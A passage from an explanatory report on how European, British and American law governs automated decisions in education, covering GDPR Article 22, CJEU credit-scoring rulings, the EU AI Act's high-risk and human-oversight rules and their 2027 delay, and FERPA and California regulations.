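Under European law, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. Rejecting someone's university application would probably qualify, while recommending an extra exercise on fractions would not. The law allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when legislation authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

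Under guidance from European data-protection authorities, an institution can't avoid the rule on decisions based "solely" on automated processing just by having someone click "approve". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the bank had made the decision. If the court had agreed, the applicant would have had no effective protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to.

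The same reasoning could apply to admissions software. Suppose a private university buys risk scores from a company and rejects 98 of every 100 applicants with high scores. Even if an admissions officer signs every rejection letter, the company's score might count as the decision. If the officer admits 40 of the 100 after reading their applications, that argument is much weaker. It is less clear how far the ruling applies to a public school that scores its own pupils, because the case involved a contract and a separate company.

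In a February 2025 ruling on the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision used their data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. So a company in Europe couldn't use trade secrecy to keep everyone from checking such a decision, as SAS tried to do in Houston.

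### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act goes further because it also covers tools that only advise. It classes four uses in education as high-risk:

- deciding on admission, or assigning people to institutions
- evaluating learning outcomes, including to steer a student's learning
- assessing what level of education someone should receive
- detecting forbidden behaviour during tests

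Automated grading and exam proctoring fit this list well. It is less clear whether the list covers dropout predictions and AI detectors for coursework, because it doesn't mention dropout and covers cheating only "during tests". The Act exempts some tools that do minor or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile individuals.

Under the EU AI Act, makers of high-risk systems will have to state how accurate they are and design them so that people can oversee them. Article 14 requires that the system enable overseers to interpret its output correctly, to disregard or reverse it, and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. Article 26 requires the school or university to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

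These duties address reviewers' authority well, and "support" could include time. They don't address what happens to a teacher whose principal objects to how often she overrules scores. The awareness requirement may also achieve little by itself, because neither the Estonian text nor the German researchers' call for scepticism improved people's judgement.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a significant decision based on a high-risk system's output, even if a person made the final decision. *XAI as Compliance and Design Strategy for Automated Grading Systems* (Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck, 2026) concludes from a legal analysis that users of automated grading have a duty to give meaningful, fair and transparent explanations. These explanations may help students more than teachers, because an explanation that makes a busy teacher more likely to accept a wrong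 grade could also show the student exactly what to dispute.

Schools don't yet have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026 until the EU amended the Act that summer. The European Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, to give time for the necessary standards and support measures (*Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). The new date for uses such as education is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the rules on classification as well as the duties of makers and users. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on that classification, so it probably has little force before December 2027.

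Other parts of the Act already apply, including its rules on prohibited practices and AI literacy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. One prohibition prevents schools from using AI to infer students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. This could rule out proctoring software that claims to detect nervousness.

### British and American rules

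Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened it. Since the Act's rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations can make significant decisions automatically in more circumstances, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. These safeguards don't apply to decisions that had "meaningful human involvement". Ofqual still bans the use of AI as the sole marker in England's exams.

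The United States has no general federal equivalent. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act lets parents, or students once they turn 18 or enter college, inspect education records and ask the school to correct inaccurate ones. If the school refuses, they can demand a hearing, but only over whether it recorded a grade correctly, not whether the student deserved a better one. If AI software gave a student 58 instead of 68 by mistake, the mark would stand as long as the school had recorded the software's output correctly. Public institutions must also provide due process, which was the basis of the Houston teachers' case.

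California has one of the more precise American definitions of human review. From January 2027, its privacy regulations will require businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including decisions about access to education, to give people notice, information and, in many cases, a way to opt out. A business avoids these duties if a person who knows how to interpret the output examines it along with any other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The rules apply to larger for-profit businesses, so a student at a public school or university can't rely on them.
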